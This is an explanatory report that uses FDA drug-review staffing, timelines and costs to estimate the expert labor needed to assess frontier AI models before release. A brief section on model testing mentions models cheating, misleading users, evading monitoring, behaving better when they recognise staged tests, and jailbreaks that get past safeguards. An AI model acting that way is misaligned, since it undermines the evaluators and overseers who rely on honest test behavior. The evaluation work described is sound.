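# FDA drug review staffing as a guide to the expert labor needed to assess AI models before release

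## How new drugs and frontier AI models are assessed before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Its physicians, chemists, statisticians and other specialists first examine the evidence for the drug, and the agency publishes figures on the labor and money this takes. Frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, are also tested before release. Their developers run most of these tests, and government institutes and independent organizations run some. No US statute requires official approval before release, though academics, executives and officials have suggested such a requirement for about ten years, often calling it "an FDA for AI". The FDA's figures can help estimate how much skilled labor that requirement, or a lighter kind of review, would take, as long as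 the reader knows what the figures count and how closely assessing a drug resembles assessing a model.

### How a drug reaches the market

A drug company must show that its drug is safe and that it works for a stated use. The company pays for laboratory and animal studies and then for trials in people, which it runs itself or through contractors. These trials typically start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA staff rarely test a drug themselves. They comment on trial plans, can halt a trial that looks unsafe, and inspect factories, but most of a review is reading and reanalyzing what the company has sent.

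After the trials, the company asks the FDA for permission to sell the product. For most conventional drugs, it submits a new drug application (NDA), which contains the trial data and describes how the drug is made. For a biological product such as an antibody, a vaccine or a gene therapy, it submits a biologics license application (BLA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), agency staff write separate assessments of the medical, chemical, statistical and pharmacological evidence, among other subjects, and then decide whether to approve the application. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles conventional drugs and most biological treatments, including antibodies, while the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines and gene therapies.

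Applications differ in how much is new in them. A new molecular entity (NME) is a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, while other NDAs cover a new form, dose or combination of known ingredients. Companies also file supplements, which are requests to change an approved product, such as its uses, label or manufacturing process. The FDA counted 128 NDAs and BLAs filed in fiscal year 2024, according to slides for its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Over that year and the one before, companies filed an average of 263 supplements a year about effectiveness and 3,105 about manufacturing, more than twenty for each new application. Dividing the agency's whole drug staff by the number of new drugs would therefore greatly overstate the staff needed for a single review.

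The FDA measures its labor in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a paid staff year of 2,080 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours. Four people who each spend a quarter of a year's hours on a task add up to one FTE, so an FTE figure shows the amount of work but not how many specialists took part.

### The laws of 1962 and 1992

Since 1938, companies have had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. Congress imposed this requirement after a poisonous elixir of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, according to a history of the agency by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. The 1938 law required manufacturers to submit proof of safety, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress amended the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that the FDA had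 declined to approve, caused severe birth defects in countries where it was sold. The amendments required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety, and barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

After that second change, the agency's speed affected companies' revenue, because a drug earns nothing while it awaits approval. By the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to acting on applications by set dates, known as goal dates. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years since, after negotiations between the agency and the industry, and the current term ends in September 2027. By the FDA's count, fees paid for 7 percent of the program in 1993 and 78 percent in 2024. The Congressional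 Research Service notes that some critics worry this dependence could affect the impartiality of the agency's scientists.

The renewals also expanded the work that the program's staff figures cover. At first, the fees could pay only for work between an application's submission and the decision on it. Later versions of the law added advice during early development and clinical trials, as well as safety monitoring after approval. The current staff total covers all of this work, so it is much larger than the number of staff needed to review applications alone.

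### What the assessment of a frontier model consists of

The Center for American Progress' August 2026 article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The article also repeats the 2026 International AI Safety Report's division of the risks into three kinds: misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons; malfunction, including loss of human control over the model; and harm to society from wide adoption, such as job losses. Tests before release mainly address misuse and malfunction, because the wider effects on society appear only once many people use a model.

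Evaluators use capability tests to assess whether a model could be misused. They may place it in an isolated computer network to see whether it can break into the other machines, or give it the laboratory problems that a maker of biological weapons would have to solve. Because a poor score can result from a weak test rather than a weak model, evaluators give the model good tools and repeated attempts, and often test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Designing these tests and interpreting the results takes experts in the relevant field, such as network intrusion or virology.

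Behavior tests examine what a model does without being asked. Evaluators stage situations in which the model could cheat on a task, mislead its user or evade monitoring, and then read the records of its reasoning and actions. Models sometimes recognize that a situation is staged and behave better as a result, which weakens the evidence from a test that finds no misbehavior.

The version of a model that a developer sells normally refuses some requests, and filters and account monitoring provide a second barrier. In safeguard tests, evaluators act as attackers and search for a "jailbreak", an input that gets past these defenses. If they find none, other testers might still find one, or the same testers might with more time.

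Outside assessors can also review the developer's test results and its argument that the model is safe enough to release, checking the methods and judging whether the conclusion follows. Of the four kinds of work, this is the closest to what an FDA reviewer does. In the other three, assessors produce evidence themselves, which in the drug system the company does and pays for. The FDA mostly does not repeat a company's tests, so the hours an outside body spends repeating a developer's tests can't be compared directly with a drug reviewer's hours.

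The main civilian evaluator in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, put its nominal total at 40 pre-release evaluations as of May 2026. That month, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It says its work covers subjects including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute, and nonprofit groups such as METR assess models by agreement with the developers.

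### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, made an early academic case for the idea in his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*. He compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs because people may see the effects of either without understanding the mechanism. He expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those that had led to the expansion of the FDA's powers. Two years later, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for FDA-style trials of algorithms. They wanted an agency that employed programmers, economists, psychologists and sociologists, with set trigger points for review because most code would not need close oversight.

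In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. The same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring developers to have a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would lead to technological stagnation and cause the United States to lose its lead.

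The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects these statements and is the most detailed treatment of the comparison. It takes no position on whether a new agency should exist, and it calls the phrase "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. The paper argues that the FDA's approach carries over best to specific applications of AI, where a regulator can check safety and effectiveness for a known use. It describes possibly intractable problems in applying the approach to the underlying general models, above all identifying every potential harm in advance, and suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for those models.

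A drug application concerns a stated use in a defined group of patients, which limits what reviewers must read. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so someone must choose which dangers to test for before anyone can estimate how many hours the assessment will take.

Other findings in the report favor the drug model. The AI Now Institute attributed the FDA's power to its control of market entry, when companies have the strongest reason to comply, and found its record after approval much weaker. It also credited the agency with making companies produce knowledge about drugs that they would not otherwise have sought. It criticized AI policy for focusing on harm while hardly asking whether products deliver their claimed benefits. Drug companies have had to prove such benefits since 1962. None of the four kinds of model test described above provides equivalent proof, so a review modeled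 on them would omit a substantial part of what FDA staff examine.

### From proposal to practice, 2025 and 2026

In July 2024 the institute's directors thought premarket enforcement for AI was a long way off, and at first they were right. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order when he took office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July gave CAISI a significant role but did not require models to be approved. Attitudes changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require models to be proven safe before release, like drugs reviewed by the FDA.

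The idea met resistance inside the administration. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued that foreign models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months regardless of what American laboratories did, so the government should harden its systems instead. On May 21, Trump postponed signing an order hours before the ceremony, saying it "could have been a blocker". The leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before launch, but Görgen points out that every part of it was voluntary for developers.

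The order that Trump signed on June 2, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days for assessment before the date the developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities that is far narrower than the full range of tests. The process is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

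OpenAI said that week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). It also published its own blueprint for a federal framework. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not enforce that, so it shut both down. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress concluded that the country now had de facto licensing, though it conceded that no single step had created it. In *The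 White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) suggested that the arrangement might be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA at least follows an established process and decides on technical grounds. The administration completed its framework for reviews in August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

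As of early December 2026, federal officials have held back models, but no federal statute requires approval before release. A writer for Just Security argues that an approval requirement would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. Bills that would provide a legal basis are pending. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31. That pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

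None of these arrangements establishes how much work an adequate assessment takes. The order sets a limit of 30 days but does not specify the size of the team. One person working normal hours supplies about 170 hours in that time, so ten people would supply about 1,700, which is less than one FTE. Whether that would be ample or far too little depends on how many hours of expert work each release needs, which the order does not state.

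## What a drug review team does and how long it has

The FDA has set who takes part in a new drug's review and how long the review should take. Suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller that Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx, is a useful example. It was an NME, the FDA approved it on the first attempt, and the review took almost exactly as long as the FDA allows for a drug of its class.

### The specialists and what each one checks

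CDER has more than two dozen review divisions, each responsible for a group of diseases or products. A division's physicians review the applications in their field, and specialists from other offices join them. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists six kinds of team member:

- The project manager plans the review with the team, tracks its milestones and is the company's main contact.
- The medical officer reviews all the studies in people and evaluates the investigators who supplied the data.
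- Pharmacology and toxicology specialists read the animal studies for signs of harm, including harm to reproduction or to a fetus.
- Clinical pharmacologists examine how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug.
- The statistician compares the way the company ran its trials with the protocol and analysis plan, and also analyzes the data independently.
- Chemists, biologists and microbiologists check what the product contains, how the company makes it, its batch records and how long it stays stable.

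Drug safety staff consider whether ordinary reporting of side effects will be enough after approval, or whether the company must run further studies or restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug. They also screen brand names, because a name that looks or sounds like another drug's can lead a pharmacist to dispense the wrong drug.

Inspectors visit clinical trial sites, the laboratories that ran the animal studies, and factories. They check whether the company's records are reliable and whether the factory can make the drug as the application describes.

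One of the Journavx trials shows why an application needs several kinds of reviewer. According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, patients with acute pain took the drug for up to 14 days in an open-label trial, meaning they knew what they were taking, and could also take acetaminophen and ibuprofen as needed. A medical officer can learn about side effects from such a trial, but a statistician would find little evidence in it that the drug relieves pain, because the other painkillers, the patients' expectations or natural recovery could account for the improvement.

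### The first 74 days

The FDA's contact with the company starts before the application arrives. The agency records its promises under the current user-fee program in a "commitment letter," *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. In it, the FDA strongly encourages the company to meet the review team, generally at least two months before applying, to agree on what a complete application will contain. The company may then send a few minor items, such as updated data on the product's stability, up to 30 days after applying, but it may not delay the full report of a main trial.

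After receiving the application, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to "file" it, which means accepting it for full review. Staff check whether the application is complete enough to review but do not yet judge whether the drug works. If major parts are missing, the agency can refuse to file it. A company can insist on a review anyway, but it then loses its scheduled discussions with the team, and the FDA generally will not ask it for further information or read later additions.

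By day 74, the FDA writes to the company about any problems it found in the filing check. The letter also gives the planned timetable and a preliminary view on whether to consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the application in public.

The FDA accepted the Journavx application for priority review in July 2024 (Kaufman, 2025, *FDA Approves Suzetrigine (VX-548), a Non-Opioid Analgesic*). FDA's *New Molecular Entity Application (NME) Approvals* dates the approval to January 30, 2025, and the agency recorded a total review time of 8.0 months, so Vertex must have completed its submission around the end of May 2024.

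### The deadlines for each stage

An application gets priority review if the drug would significantly improve the treatment, prevention or diagnosis of a serious condition. Other applications get standard review. The FDA's goal is to decide on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within ten. For new molecular entities (NMEs) and biologics license applications (BLAs), the clock starts at the end of the 60-day filing period, so the goals are about eight and twelve months from receipt. For non-NME applications, it starts on receipt, so the goals remain six and ten months.

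The FDA also commits to intermediate steps for NMEs and BLAs. The table shows the timing of each step, counted from the day the agency receives the application.

| Step | Priority review | Standard review |
|---|---|---|
| Filing decision | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Letter on filing issues and timetable | Day 74 | Day 74 |
| Late-cycle meeting, if there is no advisory committee | By about month 6 | By about month 9 |
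| Inspections complete | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Notice of studies the company must run after approval | 6 weeks before the goal date | 8 weeks before the goal date |
| Goal date | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| Goal date after a major amendment | Month 11 | Month 15 |

Under this schedule, Journavx's late-cycle meeting and the end of inspections were due around the end of November 2024, and any notice of further studies was due in mid-December.

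These goals will probably continue after the current program ends. The FDA's proposal for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 keeps the same goals for reviewing applications, according to *PDUFA VIII: FDA outlines goals, program enhancements in commitment letter*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. A separate pilot aims to review selected drugs in one to two months, according to BioPharm International's *FAQ* (2025).

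### From the discipline reviews to the decision

The specialists review their parts of the application in parallel and send the company questions as they go. The team holds an internal mid-cycle meeting to compare findings. The project manager usually calls the company within two weeks of that meeting. The cross-discipline team leader, the senior reviewer who combines the separate assessments, often joins the call. The call covers any significant problems found so far, any major safety concerns, and the team's early thinking on how to manage risks.

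The official with authority to sign the decision attends the late-cycle meeting. The FDA aims to finish the specialists' primary reviews and their supervisors' secondary reviews before this meeting. The specialists therefore have at most about six months for a priority NME and nine for a standard one, including the filing period. The company normally receives a memorandum on the remaining substantive issues at least ten days before the meeting. If the FDA is consulting an advisory committee, the late-cycle meeting takes place at least 12 days before the committee meets. The committee should meet at least six weeks before the goal date for a priority application, or at least two months before it for a standard one.

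The team continues to ask questions after the late-cycle meeting. Under the proposed new commitments, the FDA would describe the issue behind each of these late requests, to give the company context as it gathers the information. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists this among the small changes that could make reviews more efficient.

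The inspection deadlines leave two months to deal with whatever the inspectors find. If the company left a factory off its list and the FDA needs to inspect it, the agency may extend the goal date by three months.

In the last phase, according to FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry* (2005), the team finishes its reviews and settles the labeling before the signing official documents a conclusion and the agency acts. The labeling specifies for doctors which patients the drug is for, at what dose and with what warnings. It takes further expert work because the reviewers have to turn their findings into instructions that the evidence supports.

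If the FDA decides not to approve the drug in its present form, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that CDER sent 19 of these letters in 2025, covering 18 novel drugs. Under staff procedures from the FDA (2016), a division must consult the leadership of the Office of New Drugs before it sends a letter over deficiencies that would take the company a year or more to fix, for instance by repeating a clinical trial. When a company answers the letter, a new review cycle starts, which the FDA aims to finish in two months for a minor resubmission and six for a major one.

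A company can also lengthen a review by submitting a major amendment, such as the report of a large new study or a substantial reanalysis of an old one. The FDA may then extend the goal date by three months, but only once per cycle. Except in rare circumstances, it should do so only when the new material could resolve the application's problems and lead to approval in that cycle. Because the extra time is for reading new evidence, an extended review has not necessarily fallen behind.

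### What the names on a review can and cannot show

The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, with names and signatures, and counting these gives a rough measure of the team. The cover of FDA's *Multi-Discipline Review* (2019) for Vyleesi, a treatment for low sexual desire in women, lists clinical, nonclinical, statistical and clinical pharmacology reviews. It also lists the cross-discipline team leader, the division director and the office director, which makes at least seven roles.

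A memorandum in the Vyleesi file names two supervisors from the division, clinical team leader Christina Chang and deputy director Audrey Gassman. The cover lists no reviews by manufacturing reviewers, drug safety staff, inspectors or the project manager, though applications need them too.

The signatures are an even poorer guide. The signature page of FDA's *Summary Review* (2022) for a different drug has two signatures. Gerald Willett signed on June 23, and six days later Gassman added that she agreed with the team leader's recommendation to approve and that the labeling was complete. The page doesn't show how long either of them spent on the file, and it omits everyone whose work the summary drew on.

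A full list of names would overstate the labor, because hardly anyone on it would have worked only on that application. In fiscal year 2025, the division for anesthesiology, addiction and pain medicine had six original applications filed, along with three supplements about effectiveness and 97 requests to begin testing drugs in people, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. Its staff divide their time among these, and a supervisor may read only the assessments and the disputed points.

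If 20 people each spent a tenth of their working time on one application for eight months, they would supply about 1.3 FTEs. Counting the names on the review and assuming full-time work for those eight months would give 13.3, ten times too many. The FDA's average for an NME or BLA application is 7,849 staff hours, or a little under four FTEs. The names are more useful for showing which kinds of expertise a review needs, and a body that assesses AI models could draw up a similar list of specialties before it has any record of hours.

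### How long reviews take in practice

The FDA usually meets its review deadlines. It acted on time for 38 of the 40 priority NME and BLA applications filed in fiscal year 2024. Among the standard applications, it had acted on time for 27 and missed the deadline for two, and four were still pending within their deadlines.

For priority applications that companies submitted and the FDA approved within fiscal year 2025, reviews without an extension took between 5.9 and 8.0 months. The fastest, at about six months, were for non-NMEs, which do not get the extra 60 days. These figures somewhat understate review times because they leave out applications submitted that year that were still under review at the end of September 2025.

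Among the previous year's applications, Journavx and several other priority drugs took 8.0 months, while Revuforj, a leukemia drug whose company submitted a major amendment, took 9.7. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA gave first-cycle approval to 21 standard NMEs and BLAs submitted the year before. Eleven of them took exactly 12.0 months, eight took between 11.5 and 11.9, and two missed their goal dates.

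These times cover applications that succeeded on the first attempt. Of the 49 priority and 80 standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76 percent and 68 percent respectively in the first cycle, or about 37 and 54 applications. These percentages must be shares of the applications filed, although the agency elsewhere describes them as shares of the applications approved. Its list of approvals shows that in fiscal year 2025 it approved about fifty of the standard applications in the first cycle and only four in the second, so a share of approvals would have been over 90 percent.

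Some of the remaining applications were still under review when the FDA compiled the figures, so not all of them were failures. The standard rate is also unusually high. It ranged from 50 to 56 percent for applications filed in the previous four years.

When the first review cycle does not end in approval, the FDA has more work to do later. Lynozyfic, a cancer drug, spent 8.0 months in its first review, 4.7 months back with the company, and 5.7 months in a second review. In an extreme case, a combination HIV drug from Cipla went through eight cycles over six and a half years before the FDA tentatively approved it. A staffing estimate that counts one review per product and leaves out resubmissions will therefore be too low.

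### Why deadlines explain most of the difference

The deadline appears to determine how long a review takes, since so many reviews end on or just before the goal date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 637 applications that companies submitted to CDER in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) found that FDA completed 97 percent of the first reviews within its target times.

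Some divisions reviewed drugs faster than others. The median first review in the anti-infective division, for example, was about two months shorter than in the division for gastroenterology and inborn errors. To find out why, the auditors ran a regression with three factors: the target time for each application, the division that reviewed it, and how many special programs for serious conditions the drug had qualified for. The target time alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in review times. Each of the other two factors alone accounted for less than 25 percent, and all three together accounted for 85 percent.

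Much of the gap in review times between divisions came from the mix of applications they received. In the dermatology and dental division, 6 percent of applications had priority status, compared with 56 percent in the anti-infective division. After GAO adjusted for target times and special programs, most divisions' averages were within two weeks of each other. The hematology and oncology divisions were still two or three weeks faster than the rest.

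The 82 percent figure is partly a result of including three-month extensions in the target times. The FDA grants these extensions partway through a review, so a major amendment moves the deadline and the decision together. The auditors also left out applications that companies had withdrawn and those still awaiting a first decision in March 2019, and they excluded five unusually long reviews from the regression. Even so, recent approvals cluster at 8.0 and 12.0 months, which fits their finding.

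GAO measured the length of reviews in days, which is a poor guide to the hours of work that go into them. A priority review is four months shorter than a standard one, but it covers the same disciplines and applies the same standard of evidence. To finish sooner, staff presumably spend more of each week on the priority application and set other work aside.

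## How much staff time one drug application takes

FDA figures support three estimates of the labor that one application takes. Staff record about 7,800 hours on the review of an average NME or BLA, which is a little under four FTEs. The agency spends enough on such a review to pay for about 11 FTEs. Dividing the drug program's total staff by the number of new applications gives about 39. The larger estimates include a great deal of work besides reading the application.

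| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | FTEs per application |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review hours, NME or BLA | 7,849 hours ÷ 2,080 | 3.8 |
| Direct review hours, non-NME | 2,922 hours ÷ 2,080 | 1.4 |
| Cost of reviewing an NME or BLA | $3.82 million ÷ $354,000 | 10.8 |
| All program staff | 5,001 FTEs ÷ 127 applications | 39.4 |

The hours are averages for the three fiscal years to September 2025, and the other figures are for fiscal year 2024.

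### The hours that staff report

FDA employees who work on drugs record on time sheets how many hours they spend on each kind of work, such as reviewing a new application or meeting a company. To find the average hours for each type of application, the FDA divides the total hours that staff reported over three fiscal years by the number of applications that companies submitted in those years. It uses three years because many reviews begin in one fiscal year and end in another.

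Reviewing an NME or BLA took an average of 7,849 staff hours in the latest three-year period, up from 7,718 in the period that ended a year earlier. A non-NME application took an average of 2,922 hours, up from 2,869. An NME or BLA takes about 2.7 times as much review work, presumably because the agency already knows a good deal about the ingredients in non-NME applications.

If each took the average number of hours, reviewing a priority NME would take almost six people working full time for eight months, and reviewing a standard one would take just under four people for twelve months.

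However, 3.8 people could not complete these reviews in a year, because the 2,080 hours in an FTE include paid leave, and staff also need time for training and administration. If these took up a quarter of the year, each person would have 1,560 hours for applications, and 7,849 hours of review would require about five people.

The figures depend on how carefully staff fill in their time sheets. An independent evaluation of the FDA's staffing forecasts, which the agency had promised the drug industry, included a check of the time records. According to this evaluation, Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025), at least 95 percent of staff submit their time on schedule, and the software rejects impossible entries such as more than 24 hours of work in a day. Staff used to record their time for only eight weeks of the year. They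 now record it all year, but they have to submit entries only every two weeks, so some probably reconstruct their hours from memory.

The FDA also uses these records to forecast how many staff it will need. It multiplies the average hours for each type of submission by the number it expects to receive, then converts the total to FTEs. Eastern Research Group compared the forecasts with actual results for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. For CDER and CBER together, the forecasts ranged from 4.7 percent too low to 9.6 percent too high, after an adjustment for leave, training and similar time. This is good evidence that staff record their time consistently, but weaker evidence that the recorded hours are right, because the forecasts would look just as accurate if everyone always recorded a tenth too little.

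### Differences between the two centers

The published averages combine CDER and CBER, but the consultants' figures allow a comparison of the two centers for fiscal year 2024. CBER staff reported 122,933 hours on original applications that year. CBER received 12 of these, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), so each took an average of about 10,200 hours. CDER staff reported 632,827 hours on 115 applications, or about 5,500 hours each.

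Part of the difference comes from the non-NME applications, which go mainly to CDER. If all of that year's roughly 51 non-NME applications went to CDER and took the average 2,869 hours each, the center's other 64 applications took about 7,600 hours each. CBER's vaccines and gene therapies would still have needed about a third more work than CDER's NMEs and biological products.

With only 12 applications, one or two difficult ones could account for that. CBER's hours on original applications also vary sharply from year to year, doubling from about 76,000 in fiscal year 2022 to 153,000 in 2023, then falling by a fifth. An estimate for a small and unusual class of products should therefore allow for reviews that take many more hours than average.

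### What the FDA spends on a review

The best public figure for the cost of a review comes from the FDA's priority review voucher program. The FDA awards these vouchers to companies that develop certain drugs, including some for tropical diseases and rare diseases in children. A company can sell its voucher or use it to get a faster review of another drug. Whoever uses the voucher pays a fee that reflects the extra cost of a priority review, so the FDA has to publish what reviews cost.

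FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the total cost of reviewing 76 applications in fiscal year 2024 at $290.4 million, an average of $3.82 million each. Of these applications, 38 were for new molecular entities with clinical data and 38 were biologics license applications.

FDA's whole drug program cost $1,772 million and used 5,001 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in fiscal year 2024, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress*. That is about $354,000 per FTE, including a share of rent, computers and outside contracts. At that rate, $3.82 million pays for 10.8 FTEs.

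The money would pay for 10.8 staff years for an average application, but not all of that time would go to reading the application, because the program also has to train people, write guidance and maintain its computer systems.

### All the staff in the drug program

The 5,001 FTEs cover all staff work the FDA attributes to the drug review program, whether paid for by user fees or ordinary government funds. Most are in CDER and CBER.

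| Part of the FDA | FY 2021 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDER | 3,119 | 3,528 | 3,487 |
| CBER | 893 | 999 | 1,095 |
| Inspections office | 152 | 169 | 139 |
| Headquarters | 272 | 288 | 411 |
| Center for medical devices | 25 | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 4,461 | 5,001 | 5,153 |

Dividing 5,001 FTEs by the 127 original applications in the fee notice gives 39.4 FTEs per application. Counts in other FDA documents differ by one or two, which makes no practical difference. The same division gives 31 FTEs per application for CDER and 83 for CBER. CBER's figure is higher because it has few original applications but much other work, including nearly 1,900 drugs in trials.

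Not everyone in CDER reviews applications. In fiscal year 2025, about 1,313 of its FTEs were in the Office of New Drugs, which includes the medical review divisions. The Office of Translational Sciences, where the statisticians work, had 597, and the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality had 443. Another 268 were in the office that monitors drug safety. Most of the remaining quarter of FTEs were in communications, policy, compliance, management and shared services.

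The total can rise without an increase in reviewers. From fiscal year 2024 to 2025, the program grew by 152 FTEs, but CDER shrank by 41. Headquarters gained 123, by FDA estimates based partly on costs because many employees there do not report their time. The count also includes paid leave and the part of the year that employees who left during 2025 spent at the agency.

### Where the rest of the time goes

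Reviews of original applications take up about 7 percent of the program's staff time. The cost figures include 76 NMEs and BLAs, which leaves about 51 other applications out of the 127. In fiscal year 2024, reviews averaged 7,718 hours for an NME or BLA and 2,869 hours for other applications. At those rates, all 127 would take about 733,000 hours, or 352 FTEs, which is 7.0 percent of the program's 5,001 FTEs.

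The time records give almost the same result. CDER and CBER staff reported 755,760 hours on original applications that year, or 363 FTEs, 7.3 percent of the program. The table combines Eastern Research Group's hours for the two centers with submission counts from the FDA's fee notice.

| Work in fiscal year 2024 | Number | Hours for each | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 127 | 5,951 | 363 |
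| Drugs in trials | 11,888 | 133 | 759 |
| Meetings with companies | 4,951 | 45 | 107 |
| Supplements about effectiveness | 281 | 773 | 104 |
| Supplements about manufacturing | 3,296 | 74 | 117 |
| Supplements about labeling | 1,108 | 143 | 76 |
| Required studies, safety programs and annual reports after approval | 5,814 | 20 | 55 |
| Other work by CDER and CBER staff | – | – | 2,612 |
| Remaining program staff | – | – | 807 |

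In total, drugs in trials take more than twice as much staff time as original applications. Before a company tests a drug in people, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA then reviews its trial plans, changes to them and safety reports. A commercial IND counts as active if the agency has received a document about it in the past 18 months. An active IND takes only 133 hours a year on average, but there are nearly 12,000 of them.

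Because of this work, staff often know a drug well before the application arrives. The 7,849 hours don't include any of this earlier time. For each original application in fiscal year 2024, staff spent about 12,400 hours on drugs in trials, about twice what they spent on the application itself. Much of that time went to drugs that will never reach an application, so not all of it should be added to the review time for those that do. But a review team that had never seen the drug would probably need more than 7,849 hours.

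Meetings add to this familiarity. The nearly 5,000 meetings took an average of 45 staff hours each. That average includes requests the FDA answered only in writing, so a face-to-face meeting may take longer.

After approval, a change to a drug's uses can require substantial new evidence. A supplement about effectiveness took 773 hours on average, about a quarter as long as a non-NME application. Most changes to manufacturing or labeling took far less. The 27 programs that restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply risky drugs took more than 1,300 hours each.

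The work listed in the table so far, which the FDA classes as direct review, accounts for 38 percent of the hours that staff in the two centers reported. The other 62 percent includes research, policy and guidance, training, administration and leave. Some of that time supports reviews indirectly. For example, a guideline on how to design pain trials can prevent a later dispute between the company and the reviewers about the design.

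Eastern Research Group judged that direct review work was a reasonably good proxy for total workload because its share of the total was fairly steady. But in CDER that share fell from 42 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 38 percent in 2022, and then stayed there. Estimates of an organization's total workload based on direct hours should therefore allow for the share to change by a few percentage points over several years.

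The remaining 807 FTEs are mostly headquarters staff, inspectors and employees in shared services such as computing and procurement. The average of 7,849 hours seems to exclude inspectors' time, since the hours from CDER and CBER alone can account for it. In fiscal year 2024 the office that inspects drug factories contributed about 155 FTEs. If all of that time had gone to original applications, it would have added 1.2 FTEs to each one. The true addition is smaller, because inspectors have other work in the program.

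### Why the cost implies three times as much labor as the hours

In fiscal year 2024, an application for a new molecular entity (NME) or a biologics license application (BLA) took an average of 7,718 direct hours of staff time, or 3.7 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but cost enough to pay for 10.8 FTEs. The FDA says only that it uses "standard cost data." It does not publish how it assigns costs to applications, so there is no official explanation for the gap.

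Overhead probably accounts for most of it. CDER and CBER together spent $1,605 million on the drug program in fiscal year 2024, and their staff reported 3.29 million hours of direct review work. Dividing all of that spending by the direct hours gives about $488 per hour. At that rate, 7,718 hours cost $3.77 million, within 2 percent of the FDA's average of $3.82 million.

The close match could be partly luck. The hours are a three-year average while the cost is for one year, and the result depends on which costs one includes. Spreading the whole program's spending, including headquarters and inspections, over the same hours gives $4.16 million, about 9 percent above the FDA's figure. Still, both results are far closer to the FDA's figure than the $1.3 million from multiplying 3.7 FTEs by $354,000.

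If this explanation is right, about a third of the 10.8 FTEs is time spent on the application, and the rest is its share of everything else the centers need to function. A new organization would also need some of this, such as managers, training and computers, but it might not need as much research or policy work.

### The assumed cost of a priority review

The voucher notice also puts the cost of a standard review at $2.79 million and a priority review at $4.66 million. The FDA has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately. It calculates both figures by splitting the total on the assumption that a priority review costs 1.67 times as much as a standard one.

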